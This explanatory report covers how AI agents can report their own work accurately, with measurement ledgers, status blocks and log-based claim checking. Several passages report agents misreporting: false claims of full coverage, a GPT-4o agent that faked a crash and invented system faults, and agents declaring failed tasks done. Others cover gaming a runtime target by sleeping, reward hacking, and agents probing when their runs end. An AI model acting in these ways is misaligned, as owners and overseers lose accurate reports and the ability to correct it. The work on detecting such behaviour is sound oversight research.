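An agent that describes its own actions correctly may still give a false report if it repeats a subagent's false claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", as quoted by Smyth and colleagues. But relayed claims can't be the main cause of false reports in OverclaimBench, because agents falsely claimed complete coverage in 60.5% of their incomplete reviews even when subagents were prohibited. In the main experiment, Opus 5 made 36 such claims without ever using a subagent.

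## Giving the agent measurements of its own state

The harness could have counted the 31 opened messages in its log and added the count to the model's input before the model wrote the 07:00 report. How much this would help depends on what a model can tell about its own state without measurements and whether it uses the measurements it receives.

### What a model can tell without instruments

In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) tested whether models can judge the size of their own context. They took transcripts from 29 agent runs, cut each one off just before the agent first moved material out of its context, and removed everything that revealed token counts. They asked four models to estimate the size of the whole transcript and of single blocks (one message or tool result each). They also asked the models to pick the larger of two blocks whose sizes were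 within a factor of two. They then repeated the questions with a ledger of block sizes in the input.

| Model | Median error, whole transcript (without → with ledger) | Median error, single block | Correct choice of the larger block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% → 0% | 37% → 2% | 67% → 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44% → 0% | 28% → 0% | 75% → 100% |
| GLM-5 | 48% → 0% | 35% → 0% | 73% → 88% |
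| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% → 0% | 24% → 0% | 68% → 100% |

The improvement is unsurprising, since with the ledger present the task is mostly to find and copy a number. More surprisingly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still chose wrongly in 17% of pairs when it was given both sizes. The models could also judge relative size to some extent without the ledger, since they scored above the 50% expected from guessing.

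Models judge elapsed time badly too. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four model families on 68 tasks. Before a task, the models' estimates were four to seven times too long, typically minutes for work that took seconds. Afterwards, they were about ten times too long or too short.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked newer agents how long their finished runs had taken. Removing the time cues from the transcripts increased the typical error fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Claude Fable 5.1. Replaying the transcripts with the cues intact barely changed the estimates. The agents therefore worked out durations largely from text in their context, much as an outside reader would.

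Introspection is a different ability because it requires the model to report something about its internal activity that isn't in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested this with concept injection. A model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researcher adds a pattern representing a concept to those numbers, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

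*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in Lindsey's tests, detected about 20% of the injections and almost never reported one that wasn't there. If half of the trials contained an injection, a "yes" would nearly always be right, but 44% of the "no" answers would be wrong. Lindsey describes the ability as limited and the set-up as unlike anything in models' training or use.

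Others have repeated the basic result in open models and questioned what explains it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises several of these replies. Vogel reproduced the detection in a Qwen model. Godet found better-than-chance detection on a task with no yes-or-no answer, a result that would not be explained by the injection pushing the model towards answering "yes". Lederman and Mahowald investigated whether the injection makes ordinary input look unusual, so that the model infers a disturbance from the text rather than observing its own internal state.

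On the most favourable reading, these experiments show that a model can sometimes detect a planted concept. They don't show that it can tell when it is confident or working normally, which is what a mail assistant's owner would want it to report. Without instruments, an agent can report what is written in its context, including any timestamps, and make a fair guess at which of two texts is longer. It needs measurements to report token counts, durations, missed cycles and the condition of other software.

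### A ledger of the agent's own context

Xu and colleagues built the ledger from their test into a system called VISTA, which lets an agent manage its own context. It works with existing models and needs no extra training:

1. The harness divides the transcript into blocks and gives each one an identifier.
2. After every tool result, it updates the ledger. One line shows the remaining token budget, and each row gives a block's approximate size, age, type and status.
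3. The model either continues with its task or archives blocks it doesn't currently need, and writes a short summary of them.
4. The harness moves the archived text, unchanged, to a file. It leaves the summary, the file's location and its size in the context.
5. When the model needs the text again, it opens the file with an ordinary tool and can read only the relevant part.
6. If the context exceeds its budget, the harness disables ordinary tools until the model frees enough space.

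Compaction keeps only a summary, while VISTA also archives the original text in a file. The file contains only what the tool returned, so if a search returned one of five pages of results, the other four won't be in it.

The main test was LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 tasks such as sorting email or filling in spreadsheets while material piles up in the context. With Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of 128,000 tokens, the results were:

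| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Plain loop that cuts off old text | 17 (22.7%) |
| Claude Code | 32 (42.7%) |
| Automatic archiving with recovery, no ledger | 33 (44.0%) |
| VISTA without the ledger | 28 (37.3%) |
| VISTA without recovery | 34 (45.3%) |
| Full VISTA | 38 (50.7%) |

Without the ledger, the agent completed ten fewer tasks, although it could still archive and recover blocks. Over the 75 tasks, it archived 255 times, compared with 69 with the ledger, and recovered text 57 times, compared with 105. Rewording the archiving instructions or changing the ledger's layout made almost no difference. On two other benchmarks, the ledger raised the success rate from 50.0% to 58.0% and from 68.5% to 73.3%.

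The gain from 22.7% to 50.7% overstates what the ledger contributes, because an agent with a fixed rule that archived context automatically solved 33 of the 75 tasks (44%). An agent that managed its own context without a ledger did worse than that, while one with a ledger solved five more tasks than the fixed rule. Each method was run only once per task, so the five-task difference could be chance. The agent with the ledger archived something in only 29 of its 75 runs, so some of the improvement may come from other parts of VISTA, such as a guard that automatically moves large tool results to files.

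The benefit also depends on how much material accumulates. When LOCA-Bench added 8,000 tokens, VISTA solved 86.7% of tasks and the plain loop solved 84.0%. At 256,000 tokens, VISTA solved 32.0% and the plain loop 12.0%. A mail assistant that starts each cycle with a short context would gain little from such a ledger, but an agent that works on one problem all day might gain a lot.

Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that an agent needs both recovery and information about its context. Suppose its history consists of N unrelated blocks of k bits each, but the context holds only B bits. Later, someone asks for one randomly chosen block, word for word. Without recovery, the chance of a correct answer is limited:

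P(correct) ≤ B/(Nk) + 1/k

With 100 blocks of 1,000 bits and room for 20,000 bits, the limit is about 20%. An agent that can reopen archived blocks can always answer correctly if the pointers to the files and one reopened block fit in the context.

The other half of the argument concerns what to archive. Suppose there are n blocks, and one of them is large and no longer needed. All the others are needed later, and each is smaller by a factor of κ. The context is over budget by exactly the size of the large block. An agent that can identify this block archives it and is finished. Otherwise it may archive up to κ needed blocks, which it will have to reopen. If the agent has I bits of information about which block is the large one, the expected number of needed blocks it archives is at least

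κ × (1 − (I + 1)/ν), where ν = log₂((n − κ)/κ)

and zero if the formula gives a negative number. For 100 blocks with κ = 4, an agent with no information archives at least 3.1 needed blocks on average. Choosing at random gives 3.9.

The agent therefore needs recovery to answer correctly. Size information only saves effort, because the agent can reopen whatever it wrongly archived. The proof also doesn't show that the model has to receive the sizes. A harness could archive the largest block itself, but ordinary code often can't determine whether the task still needs that block. The practical reason to show the model a ledger is that the model can combine the sizes with its understanding of the task.

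### Facts inserted at every cycle

Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes a system that gives a long-running agent a broader set of measurements. At the start of every cycle, ordinary code collects facts from the running system and its saved history and inserts them in the model's instructions. Brady calls this block the "sensorium". It contains:

- the time, how long the system has been up, and the current cycle's identifier
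- where the current input came from and how much is waiting
- scheduled jobs that are pending or overdue
- the recent success rate, the trend in costs, and recent failures
- the progress, token use and elapsed time of any sub-agents at work
- planned tasks

When the input grows too long, the code cuts less important material but always keeps the sensorium. The agent receives these facts without calling a tool, so it can learn of problems it didn't already suspect. An earlier version counted successes only since the last restart. Brady switched to the saved history because the earlier figures were lost at each restart and fluctuated with so few cases.

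Some of these facts are better supported than others. The time comes from a clock. Ordinary code calculates the success rate from a log of past cycles, but a language model writes the log entries, including the outcomes, so the rate is based on self-reports. In Brady's deployment, 383 of 494 entries (77.5%) recorded a success, and nobody checked how many of those successes were real. The count of failed tool calls, 138 out of 3,797, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's opinion of its work.

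The deployment lasted 23 days, and the agent ran on 19 of them, with Brady as its only operator. Brady found 98 log entries that matched diagnostic keywords and selected five episodes to illustrate what the system could do. Three of the five involved faults that the agent diagnosed in its own system:

- On 15 March, the agent noticed that the records of individual cycles were missing although the daily totals had survived. It suggested that the records existed only in memory and disappeared at a restart, and that cycles never received a final status. Its report led to repairs.
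- On 18 March, it examined repeated failures by the sub-agent that writes code. The system had marked four of five assignments as "succeeded", but in those four the sub-agent had only described what it would do and had run no code.
- On 21 March, it discovered that a sub-agent's questions were entering its own input as though the operator had typed them. Brady confirmed the fault and replaced the tool responsible.

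In the other two episodes, the agent described the limits of its self-inspection and wrote an email reply that drew on that morning's web conversation. Brady also describes a related fault from 28 March in the appendix. When asked "how are you doing?", the agent looked through its recent cycles and found some listed as pending with zero tokens, although it had called tools successfully during them. It correctly traced this to a missing step at the end of each cycle.

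These cases are good evidence that an agent with access to its own records can find real faults, but much weaker evidence that the sensorium helps, because the agent found the missing and unfinished records with tools that search the log. Brady ran no comparison without the sensorium and did not audit whether the agent's diagnoses were correct, so the number of wrong diagnoses is unknown. Before the sensorium existed, the agent gave generic greetings and didn't mention earlier work when a session resumed, but this was an informal observation.

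Most of the faults were in the records, so a status block built from those records would have shown zero tokens for a busy cycle and success for a sub-agent that did nothing.

### A status block for the mail assistant

The mail assistant needs only a few lines. Before the model writes the morning report, the harness could insert this:

```
Status at 07:00:02, computed by the harness from its log
Period          23:00 to 07:00, no gaps in the log
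Cycles          14 of 16 completed
                03:00 and 03:30 stopped by rate limit
Last completed  06:33
New messages    40 found: 31 opened, 9 sender and subject only
Replies         4 accepted by the mail server
                1 outcome unknown (03:00)
Mail access     working at 07:00:01
```

The block supports some of the statements the assistant might make and not others:

| Statement | Does the block support it? |
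|---|---|
| "I completed 14 of 16 scheduled cycles." | Yes |
| "The server accepted four replies, and a fifth may not have gone out." | Yes |
| "I checked your mail all night." | Only if the report adds that two cycles stopped early |
| "I read all 40 messages." | No, it opened 31 |
| "Your clients have received my replies." | No, the server's acceptance doesn't prove delivery |
| "Nothing urgent came in." | No, the block counts messages and doesn't describe their contents |
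| "I am working normally." | Only in a narrower form, such as "the last cycle finished at 06:33 and I can reach the mailbox" |

Each line gives a number with its total, or a time, so the model has less to interpret. A line like "Replies: mostly fine" would encourage the model to report vaguely. If the harness has no value for a line, it should write "not recorded", as in the log.

The block takes up perhaps 150 tokens, which adds 0.15% to a context of 100,000 tokens. The block should go near the end of the input, because providers charge less for text they have already processed, and a clock near the beginning would make everything after it count as new.

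### Readings named after emotions

Springdrift's sensorium also has a line that begins "desperation 34%, calm 61%, confidence 58%". After each cycle, ordinary code computes five such readings on a scale from 0 to 100. The code's inputs include failed tool calls, failed sub-agents and the decisions of safety gates, which can reject an action or a finished response.

| Reading | How the code computes it |
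|---|---|
| Desperation | Adds points for retrying a failed tool, for failed tool calls, for consecutive cycles with failures and for gate rejections. Rejections of finished responses add the most: 30, 55 or 80 points as they accumulate |
| Calm | Moves 15% of the way, each cycle, towards a target of 85, minus 15 for each failed tool call and 20 for each gate rejection, with a further reduction for failed sub-agents |
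| Confidence | 40 points for finding similar past cases, up to 40 for the recent success rate and up to 20 for the tool success rate |
| Frustration | Up to 50 points for the tool failure rate and 30 for the sub-agent failure rate, 15 for each response a gate sends back for changes, and up to 20 for heavy token use |
| Pressure | 45% desperation, 25% frustration, 15% lack of confidence and 15% lack of calm |

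Brady tracks these because Anthropic measured emotion-like patterns inside a model and linked desperation to reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the work. Springdrift can't measure a model's internal activity, so Brady assumes that the same states leave traces in behaviour, and acknowledges that this is an extrapolation.

On 5 April, a bug caused a safety gate to reject every response, even one-word acknowledgements. Desperation rose from 0 to 80% over two cycles, while calm stayed at 83%. According to Brady, this gap correctly distinguished a sudden system fault from a gradual decline. But the formulas would produce such a gap after any sudden run of rejections. If calm starts at 85 and a gate rejects one response, calm's target drops to 65, but its reading drops only to 82 (0.85 × 85 + 0.15 × 65). The readings depended on the gate's decisions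 and would have been the same whatever was happening inside the model.

"Confidence" has a similar problem, because it measures how familiar and trouble-free the work has been. The formula gives 100 when the mail assistant finds a similar past case, its recent work counts as successful and all its tool calls go through, even if it has just sent a client the wrong answer.

Brady also points out that the readings would not show any internal pressure on a model if its tool calls succeeded and its responses passed the gates. The readings are useful summaries of recent trouble, but they don't measure what their names suggest. A line such as "3 responses rejected in a row" gives the useful information and is less likely to lead the assistant to tell its owner that it felt desperate.

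Leaving out inner states may discard important information, since they may affect an agent's work, but researchers have no agreed way to measure them. Reading a model's internal activity requires access that customers of a commercial provider usually lack. Validating a reading computed from behaviour would require comparing it with internal measurements on an open model, which Brady did not do. Until someone does, an assistant asked about its mood can report its recent errors and say that it has no measurements beyond those.

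### Accurate information that the agent doesn't use

A status block helps only if the model uses it. Every agent in the AgentTime tests could check a clock. When prompted to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of that period in 63% of runs, but Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. Given 16 times as long for the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long. Running Fable in Astra's harness made little difference.

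A status block might have helped Fable, which had a clock available but didn't receive the time in every input. But Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an earlier test, TicToc, in which agents kept failing to judge whether their information was too old to rely on, even when they had timestamps.

An agent can also have correct information in its notes and still fail at its task. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied agents that wrote a reflection after each failed attempt at a task. In 16 simulated environments where the agents were stuck, none of their 121 reflections named the object they were supposed to find. When a program extracted the signs of failure from the record instead, 86% of the notes named the right object, but the agents solved only three of the 16 environments.

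*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a banking agent that faked a crash. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and had to verify customers before giving them billing data. A user who had not passed the check warned that unless the agent gave the information, "the LLM connection will die". The agent replied with an invented Python error message that included a memory address, and did so twice more. It returned to normal when the user offered a one-time password. This happened once, in an uncontrolled test, and the full fake crash did not recur in the researchers' experiments.

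In those experiments, GPT-4o worked under rules that left it fewer and fewer honest ways to respond, while another model played a frustrated customer. Under the four mildest sets of rules, the agent invented no obstacles in 360 turns. Under two stricter sets, it invented them in six of eight long sessions. In one case, it blamed a slow hand-off to a billing module, although its instructions mentioned no such module.

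At the stricter of those two levels, the rules also barred the agent from retracting earlier claims, and its prompt contained fragments of error messages. Because GPT-4o's instructions ruled out honest answers, the experiments don't measure how often deployed agents invent faults.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that correct information did not restore honest behaviour once the inventions were established. The evidence is six single trials in which the researchers inserted the customer's real balance and next payment into the conversation. The agent used the figures when they arrived at turn 5, before it had invented anything. When they arrived at turn 10, after one invention, it acknowledged them but still claimed there were system problems. In the other four trials, it ignored them.

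In two of those four, the agent was under the rule against retracting claims. The late insertions also came further into the conversation, so the number of inventions may not have caused the difference. Rodríguez and colleagues call the results suggestive and say they need replication.

The trials don't test a status block either. The inserted facts were billing data, and no trial showed the agent that the system it was blaming was working. The harness would also supply a status block from the start, which is closer to the one trial where the agent used the information. The safest lesson is to provide accurate facts early and not to rely on them to correct an account the agent has already given.

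When a reading must trigger an action, the harness should take that action itself. For example, if the mail token has expired, the harness can block the send tool and alert the owner, whether or not the model mentions the problem.

### Readings as targets, and readings that go out of date

An agent can start treating a displayed measure as a target. In the AgentTime tests, an agent could satisfy a request to work for an hour by finishing early and waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs and found 14 in which it explicitly slept after it appeared to have finished. Its runtimes matched the requests well, but in those 14 runs that didn't mean it had worked the whole time. If the mail assistant's block displayed "replies sent today", the assistant might start answering messages that need no answer.

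The risk is greater if developers reward a model during training for the numbers it sees. When Xu and colleagues trained a small model to manage its context, they rewarded success at the task and penalised only clear errors, such as invalid calls or an overfull context. They did not reward the number of archive calls, the space saved or the accuracy of its size estimates, because a model could raise such figures by archiving everything.

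An early design for Springdrift let the emotion readings adjust the safety gates. Brady dropped the idea because an agent under pressure could have loosened the checks on its own behaviour.

An owner can reduce these risks by showing the assistant facts rather than scores, and by judging it partly on measures it doesn't receive, such as a weekly sample of replies that the owner reads. It may also be better to leave out some information, such as a precise countdown to the end of a run. A mail assistant doesn't need one, and an agent trying to avoid oversight could use it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention an investigation of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end.

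Every reading also describes a moment that has already passed. When Springdrift's agent inspected its own unfinished cycle, it found only what had happened up to the inspection. The mail assistant's block from 07:00:02 can't show that the morning report was delivered, because the report doesn't exist yet. If a message arrives at 07:00:20, while the model is still writing, the count of 40 is already out of date.

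A timestamp is usually enough for a report, because "As of 07:00, I had found 40 new messages" stays true however many arrive later. But an agent needs a fresh reading before it acts. VISTA updates its ledger after every tool result, and the mail assistant's harness can likewise recheck the thread just before sending a reply, in case the owner has already answered.

An agent can also receive the time outside its prompt. *ChronoState* (2026) studies a design in which elapsed time influences a model's choice of action through a hidden numerical input. The model can't misquote a clock reading because the reading never appears as text. The experiments didn't include the full agent loop, so they don't show whether the method would work in an agent that runs for weeks. The owner also couldn't check the time in the prompt when an action came too late.

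## Checking a report against the log before anyone relies on it

The mail assistant may write that it read all 40 messages even when its input includes a correct status block. The harness can hold the 07:00 report for a few seconds, compare it with the log, and correct it before the owner reads it.

### The procedure

1. Split the report into single claims.
2. Sort them into actions ("I sent the reply"), non-actions ("I did not touch the archive"), outcomes ("the meeting is booked") and explanations ("the reply failed because the server was busy").
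3. Find the log entries that bear on each claim.
4. Give each claim one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undetermined.
5. Correct the report.
6. Send anything still undetermined to a person, and name the record that would settle it.

Fixed rules can do part of almost every step:

| Step | What fixed rules can do | What needs a model |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Separate sentences and list items | Separate several claims within one sentence |
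| Sort | Recognise set phrases such as "I sent" | Classify free wording |
| Find entries | Match recipients, message identifiers, times and tool names | Match a description such as "the client with the contract question" |
| Give a verdict | Compare counts and times, and detect missing entries | Judge whether a text supports a summary or an explanation |
| Correct | Replace a number or delete a claim | Reword a sentence, which then needs its own check |
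| Send on | All of it | Nothing |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked claims with rules first and used a model for the rest. If a claim named a file or command, their program searched the log for the same text. A claim that the agent had not touched a file passed if the log recorded no action on that file. The rules decided 45.2% of the verdicts and the model 52.8%, although coding logs are full of exact names.

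Splitting a report into claims can introduce errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-checked a similar step, in which a model listed the intentions an agent had stated, and found that 33 of the 171 listed items were not in the text. If the model has to quote the words behind each claim, ordinary code can at least reject quotations that don't appear in the report.

The harness also needs a fixed meaning for each claim before it checks the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires a claim to specify the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Otherwise, a checker that finds 31 opened messages could then count glancing at a subject line as "reading" a message.

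One exception contradicts a claim about "every" or "all", even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim is harder because the checker needs evidence that no relevant event is missing from the records. That evidence should preferably come from a second record that the agent and its operators don't control.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat window had logged a confirmation, but the authorisation server's complete log held no approval, which contradicted the firm's claim. For another, the server had lost that hour's log, which might have contained the approval, so the verdict was undetermined. Nobody has tested how well people or programs apply these rules.

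A search that finds nothing can be misleading too. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, rechecked ten software fixes that an agent on their own platform had announced. They found the promised code in the named file in six cases and in a different file in two. In another case, the file had the right name but was in a directory they hadn't searched. They couldn't reproduce their negative verdict on the remaining case. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often agents announce fixes they haven't made, but they do show that "not found" should mean "contradicted" only if the search covered every place the evidence could be.

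### The verdict on the morning report

The mail assistant's report was: "I checked your mail all night, read all 40 messages and sent 5 replies." Suppose the owner has agreed in advance that "all night" means completing every scheduled cycle, "read" means fetching the full text, and "sent" means that the mail server accepted the reply. The harness can then reach each verdict with fixed rules:

| Claim | Relevant log entries | Verdict |
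|---|---|---|
| "Checked your mail all night" | 16 scheduled cycles: 14 completed, 2 stopped by a rate limit | Contradicted |
| "Read all 40 messages" | 40 new messages found, 31 opened | Contradicted |
| "Sent 5 replies": four of them | Four send calls, each followed by the server's acceptance | Supported |
| "Sent 5 replies": the fifth | One send call at 03:00 that timed out | Undetermined |

Reading the Sent folder may settle whether the fifth reply was sent. If the reply is there, the log and the folder together support all five. If it is still missing after the longest possible delay, the correct number is four. Otherwise the verdict stays undetermined.

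A correction should keep the work that the assistant really did. "I can't confirm that I read your mail" would avoid a false claim, but it would also hide the 31 messages the assistant opened. Yang and colleagues recommend testing for this kind of overcaution, because a scoring system that only penalises false claims rewards agents for leaving things out. The corrected report could be:

> "By the 06:30 check I had found 40 new messages. I opened 31 and saw only the sender and subject of the other nine, which are listed below. I completed 14 of 16 scheduled checks; the ones at 03:00 and 03:30 stopped early because of a rate limit. The mail server accepted four replies. A fifth timed out at 03:00, and I don't know whether it was sent. Could you check the Sent folder before you write to that client again?"

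If the harness can read the Sent folder, it should do so before 07:00 and replace the last two sentences with the result. If a model writes the correction, the new text has to go through the same check. After a second failure, the harness can send a plain list of figures so that the owner still gets a briefing.

### Letting code fill in the numbers

The harness could also stop the model from writing the figures in the first place. A programmer writes fixed sentences with gaps, and code fills the gaps from the log:

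> "Completed [completed] of [scheduled] checks. Found [new] new messages and opened [opened]. The server accepted [accepted] replies; [unknown] are unconfirmed."

This would have prevented both contradicted claims in the morning report. It would also prevent what Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call a "count without a record". For example, coding agents reported that they had added 62 new tests when their logs contained only a few writes and a commit, so nobody could check the number from the session. Every gap in a template needs a query to fill it, so a number with no record can't appear.

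Yang and colleagues describe a miscount that a template could have prevented. An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when a line of code that counted the files would have returned 10. The wrong total also went into the project's status file, which the agent later had to correct.

Templates move the risk of error from the model to the programmer. If the query counts a message twice when the assistant opens it twice, the report will be wrong in the same way every morning until someone notices. The template also needs to show the log's "not recorded" mark where data is missing. It can't mention an event that nobody anticipated, such as a client's threat to cancel a contract.

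The model can still write a paragraph about the messages' content. Code can reject any digits in it, but the checker also needs to look for words such as "all" and "everything", which are claims about quantity too. Letting the model choose where to insert the figures is riskier than using fixed sentences. It could write "I read [new] messages", and the harness would insert 40, the number of new messages, even if the model had read fewer.

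Neither Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich nor Yang and colleagues tested templates, so the argument for using them is based on how templates work rather than on measured results. Templates suit a mail assistant, whose reports have the same form every day, better than a coding agent, whose work changes with each task.

### How well models check claims

Explanations and free wording still need a model, and two of the studies of real coding sessions tested one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took 99 claims that their rules couldn't place, judged by hand whether an action in the log supported each one, and compared their answers with the model's:

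| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: supported** | 29 | 7 |
| **Human: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

The model agreed with the human on 55 of the 99 claims. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human had judged unsupported. Cohen's kappa was only 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts on whether claims were true.

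Yang and colleagues got much better results with FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the records that precede it, and guidance based on the kinds of false claims they had found earlier. They ran it on 419 reports and scored 2,356 claims from 409 of them. The baseline was the same model given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
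| Warnings that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims detected (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision P and recall R in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 for unfaithful claims (88.91% for FaithDetector) and the F1 for faithful ones (97.21%). FaithDetector's 12.64-point advantage over the baseline has a 95% interval of 9.71 to 15.49 points. Both used the same model, so the improvement comes from the procedure, although the test doesn't show which part of it helped.

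The macro-F1 of about 56% in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's table should not be compared with FaithDetector's 93%, because the samples differ. Theirs contained only claims that the rules had failed to classify, while FaithDetector's also included easy claims and left out any that the annotators couldn't settle. Almost two-thirds of the claims in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample were unsupported, whereas FaithDetector's precision and recall imply that only about a fifth of the claims in its sample were unfaithful.

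The two studies also differed in what counted as support for a claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a logged action that supported it, while Yang and colleagues accepted reasonable inferences from the records. One agent reported that installing some packages had created a particular file, as that command normally does. The annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never looked for the file.

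The first result suggests using a model's "unsupported" labels but not relying on its "supported" ones. The human agreed with 26 of the model's 33 "unsupported" labels but only 29 of its 66 "supported" labels. The second result suggests that a strong model with good instructions can help a reviewer decide what to read first, though it still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight.

FaithDetector's warnings, like the watchdog's alarms, would be less reliable for an agent that rarely fails. If 50 of 1,000 claims were false, about a third of its warnings would be wrong. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may contain the same errors as the detector's output, which would make the scores too high.

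### What a log cannot settle

A better checker can't make up for evidence that isn't in the log. Zhao proves that if two different histories leave identical records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, the only safe verdict for a checker that reads only those records is "undetermined". The checker must give the same verdict for both histories, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong for one of them.

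The 03:00 timeout is one such record, and a success response can be another. Suppose a calendar service returns "saved" but a fault prevents it from storing the meeting. The log would look the same if the service had stored the meeting, so it can support "the calendar reported success" but not "the meeting is in the calendar". Telling the two cases apart requires a new observation, most obviously a postcondition check, which here means reading the calendar again. The same distinction applies to the four replies in the morning report, which count as supported because the owner agreed to treat the server's acceptance as sending.

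The log may also be missing events. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed and hash-chained log passed every integrity check but listed only three external emails, while the firm's mail gateway showed four from the agent's account. Even with both records, the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had sent the fourth, because people could use the same account. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a hash chain over a harness's own log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

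A log often doesn't show why something happened. It supports "the 03:00 check stopped because of a rate limit", since the provider gave that reason when it refused the call. But for "the reply timed out because the mail server was overloaded", the log supports only the timeout, which has many possible causes that nobody tested. The harness should shorten that claim to "the reply timed out".

### Reading the result again

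Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, measured how far an agent's signal that it has finished can be trusted. They gave agents 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. Each agent attempted every task on the normal site and again on a version with an added obstacle, such as a slow response, a decory record or a false success message. The researchers scored each run by the data stored on the site, regardless of what the agent said. To pass a task such as marking five invoice emails as read, an agent had to change all five and leave every other message unchanged.

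Six of the agents received the web pages as text. Four of them declared completion at the end of 99–100% of their altered runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed, depending on the agent. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but this didn't make their declarations more reliable, since 55% and 58% of the runs they declared complete had failed.

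In 504 of the altered runs, the site returned a success message without making the change, and 70% of these runs failed. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the false message and declared the task complete at its fifth step without checking the order's status. It had completed the same task on the normal site.

These figures don't measure how often agents make false statements, because an agent can end a run without claiming success. The obstacles also didn't cause every failure, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest agent, failed 28% of tasks on the normal sites too. The obstacles were deliberate, and newer models may cope better. People could usually work around them. In a subset of 140 tasks, people's success rate on the first attempt fell from 76.4% to 66.4%, while the six agents' rates on the full set fell by 18 to 28 points.

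A harness shouldn't treat an agent's "done" as evidence that a task is done. After the server accepts a reply, the mail assistant's harness can look in the Sent folder and confirm that there is only one copy of the message, with the right recipient and text. It should also check that the cycle sent nothing else, following the scoring rule that Yin and colleagues used.

Yin and colleagues recommend this kind of second look but didn't test it. In Wang's matched trials, described earlier, it reduced wrong final claims for two of the three models. The websites were built so that an agent that looked could always detect the problem, but a real service might show the same wrong information twice, for instance from a saved copy of the page. The second reading should therefore come from the server's stored data.

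### What the checks cost

For the mail assistant, a postcondition check requires one extra read per reply, or about five a night, and no model call. Writing and maintaining a separate check for each kind of action takes more effort. A check that runs too soon can also raise a false alarm, because a Sent folder may lag behind the server. It makes sense to start with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending, deleting and paying. Some outcomes, such as whether a client has read a reply, can't be checked by any means the owner would accept.

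Checks that need judgement take more work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents SAURON, a checker that can query both an agent's log and the final state of the systems it used. One model proposes findings and gives the location of the evidence for each. Code compares exact values with the source. A separate model call judges findings that need interpretation, and it receives only the finding and the cited passage. SAURON accepts a verdict only if verified findings support it.

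SAURON reached an F1 of 0.96 for finding unmet requirements, compared with 0.92 for the best alternative, on 100 personal-assistant jobs with 2,586 requirements that people had already judged. The test cost $297.69, or about $3 per job and 12 cents per requirement. In a second test, with 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, it detected 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs. Each check in that test took about 30 seconds and cost $0.21.

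At $0.21 a check, checking one morning report a day would cost about $77 a year, while checking all 48 cycles would cost about $10 a day. The assistant's owner might reasonably pay to check the morning report and use ordinary code for the rest. These figures are rough because the price depends on the length of the log and the number of claims.

The second test also shows that a checker needs more than the log. Some of the faults were silent write failures, in which an action appeared to work but changed nothing. Sanayei and colleagues scored each checker by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. On these faults, SAURON scored 1.00, while two other model judges that received the full log scored −0.10 and −0.20, so they flagged a larger share of the clean runs than of the faulty ones. Checking only the final state isn't enough either. Without the log, SAURON's F1 on a smaller set of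 cases fell by 0.15.

Removing the separate model call reduced F1 by 0.03 and the cost by about a third. Using a model for the exact comparisons made no measurable difference to accuracy, partly because the test contained few such comparisons. For a report made up mostly of counts, code is the better choice because it costs almost nothing and gives the same answer every time.

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on their own benchmark, and all the personal-assistant runs came from one agent, so it may do worse elsewhere. An owner would also need to change its rule of marking any unsettled requirement as unmet when it runs out of budget. That rule may suit a training score, but in a morning report it would present a lost log entry as a failure by the assistant.

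### Keeping the evidence with each claim

An owner who doubts a verdict should be able to open the entries behind it without searching the whole log. SAURON stores each verdict with a receipt that lists the evidence it used. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) does something similar for whole sessions. Ordinary code first extracts the messages, tool calls and results. A model then groups them and adds links such as "supports" and "checked_by", so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and work back to the file or test behind it.

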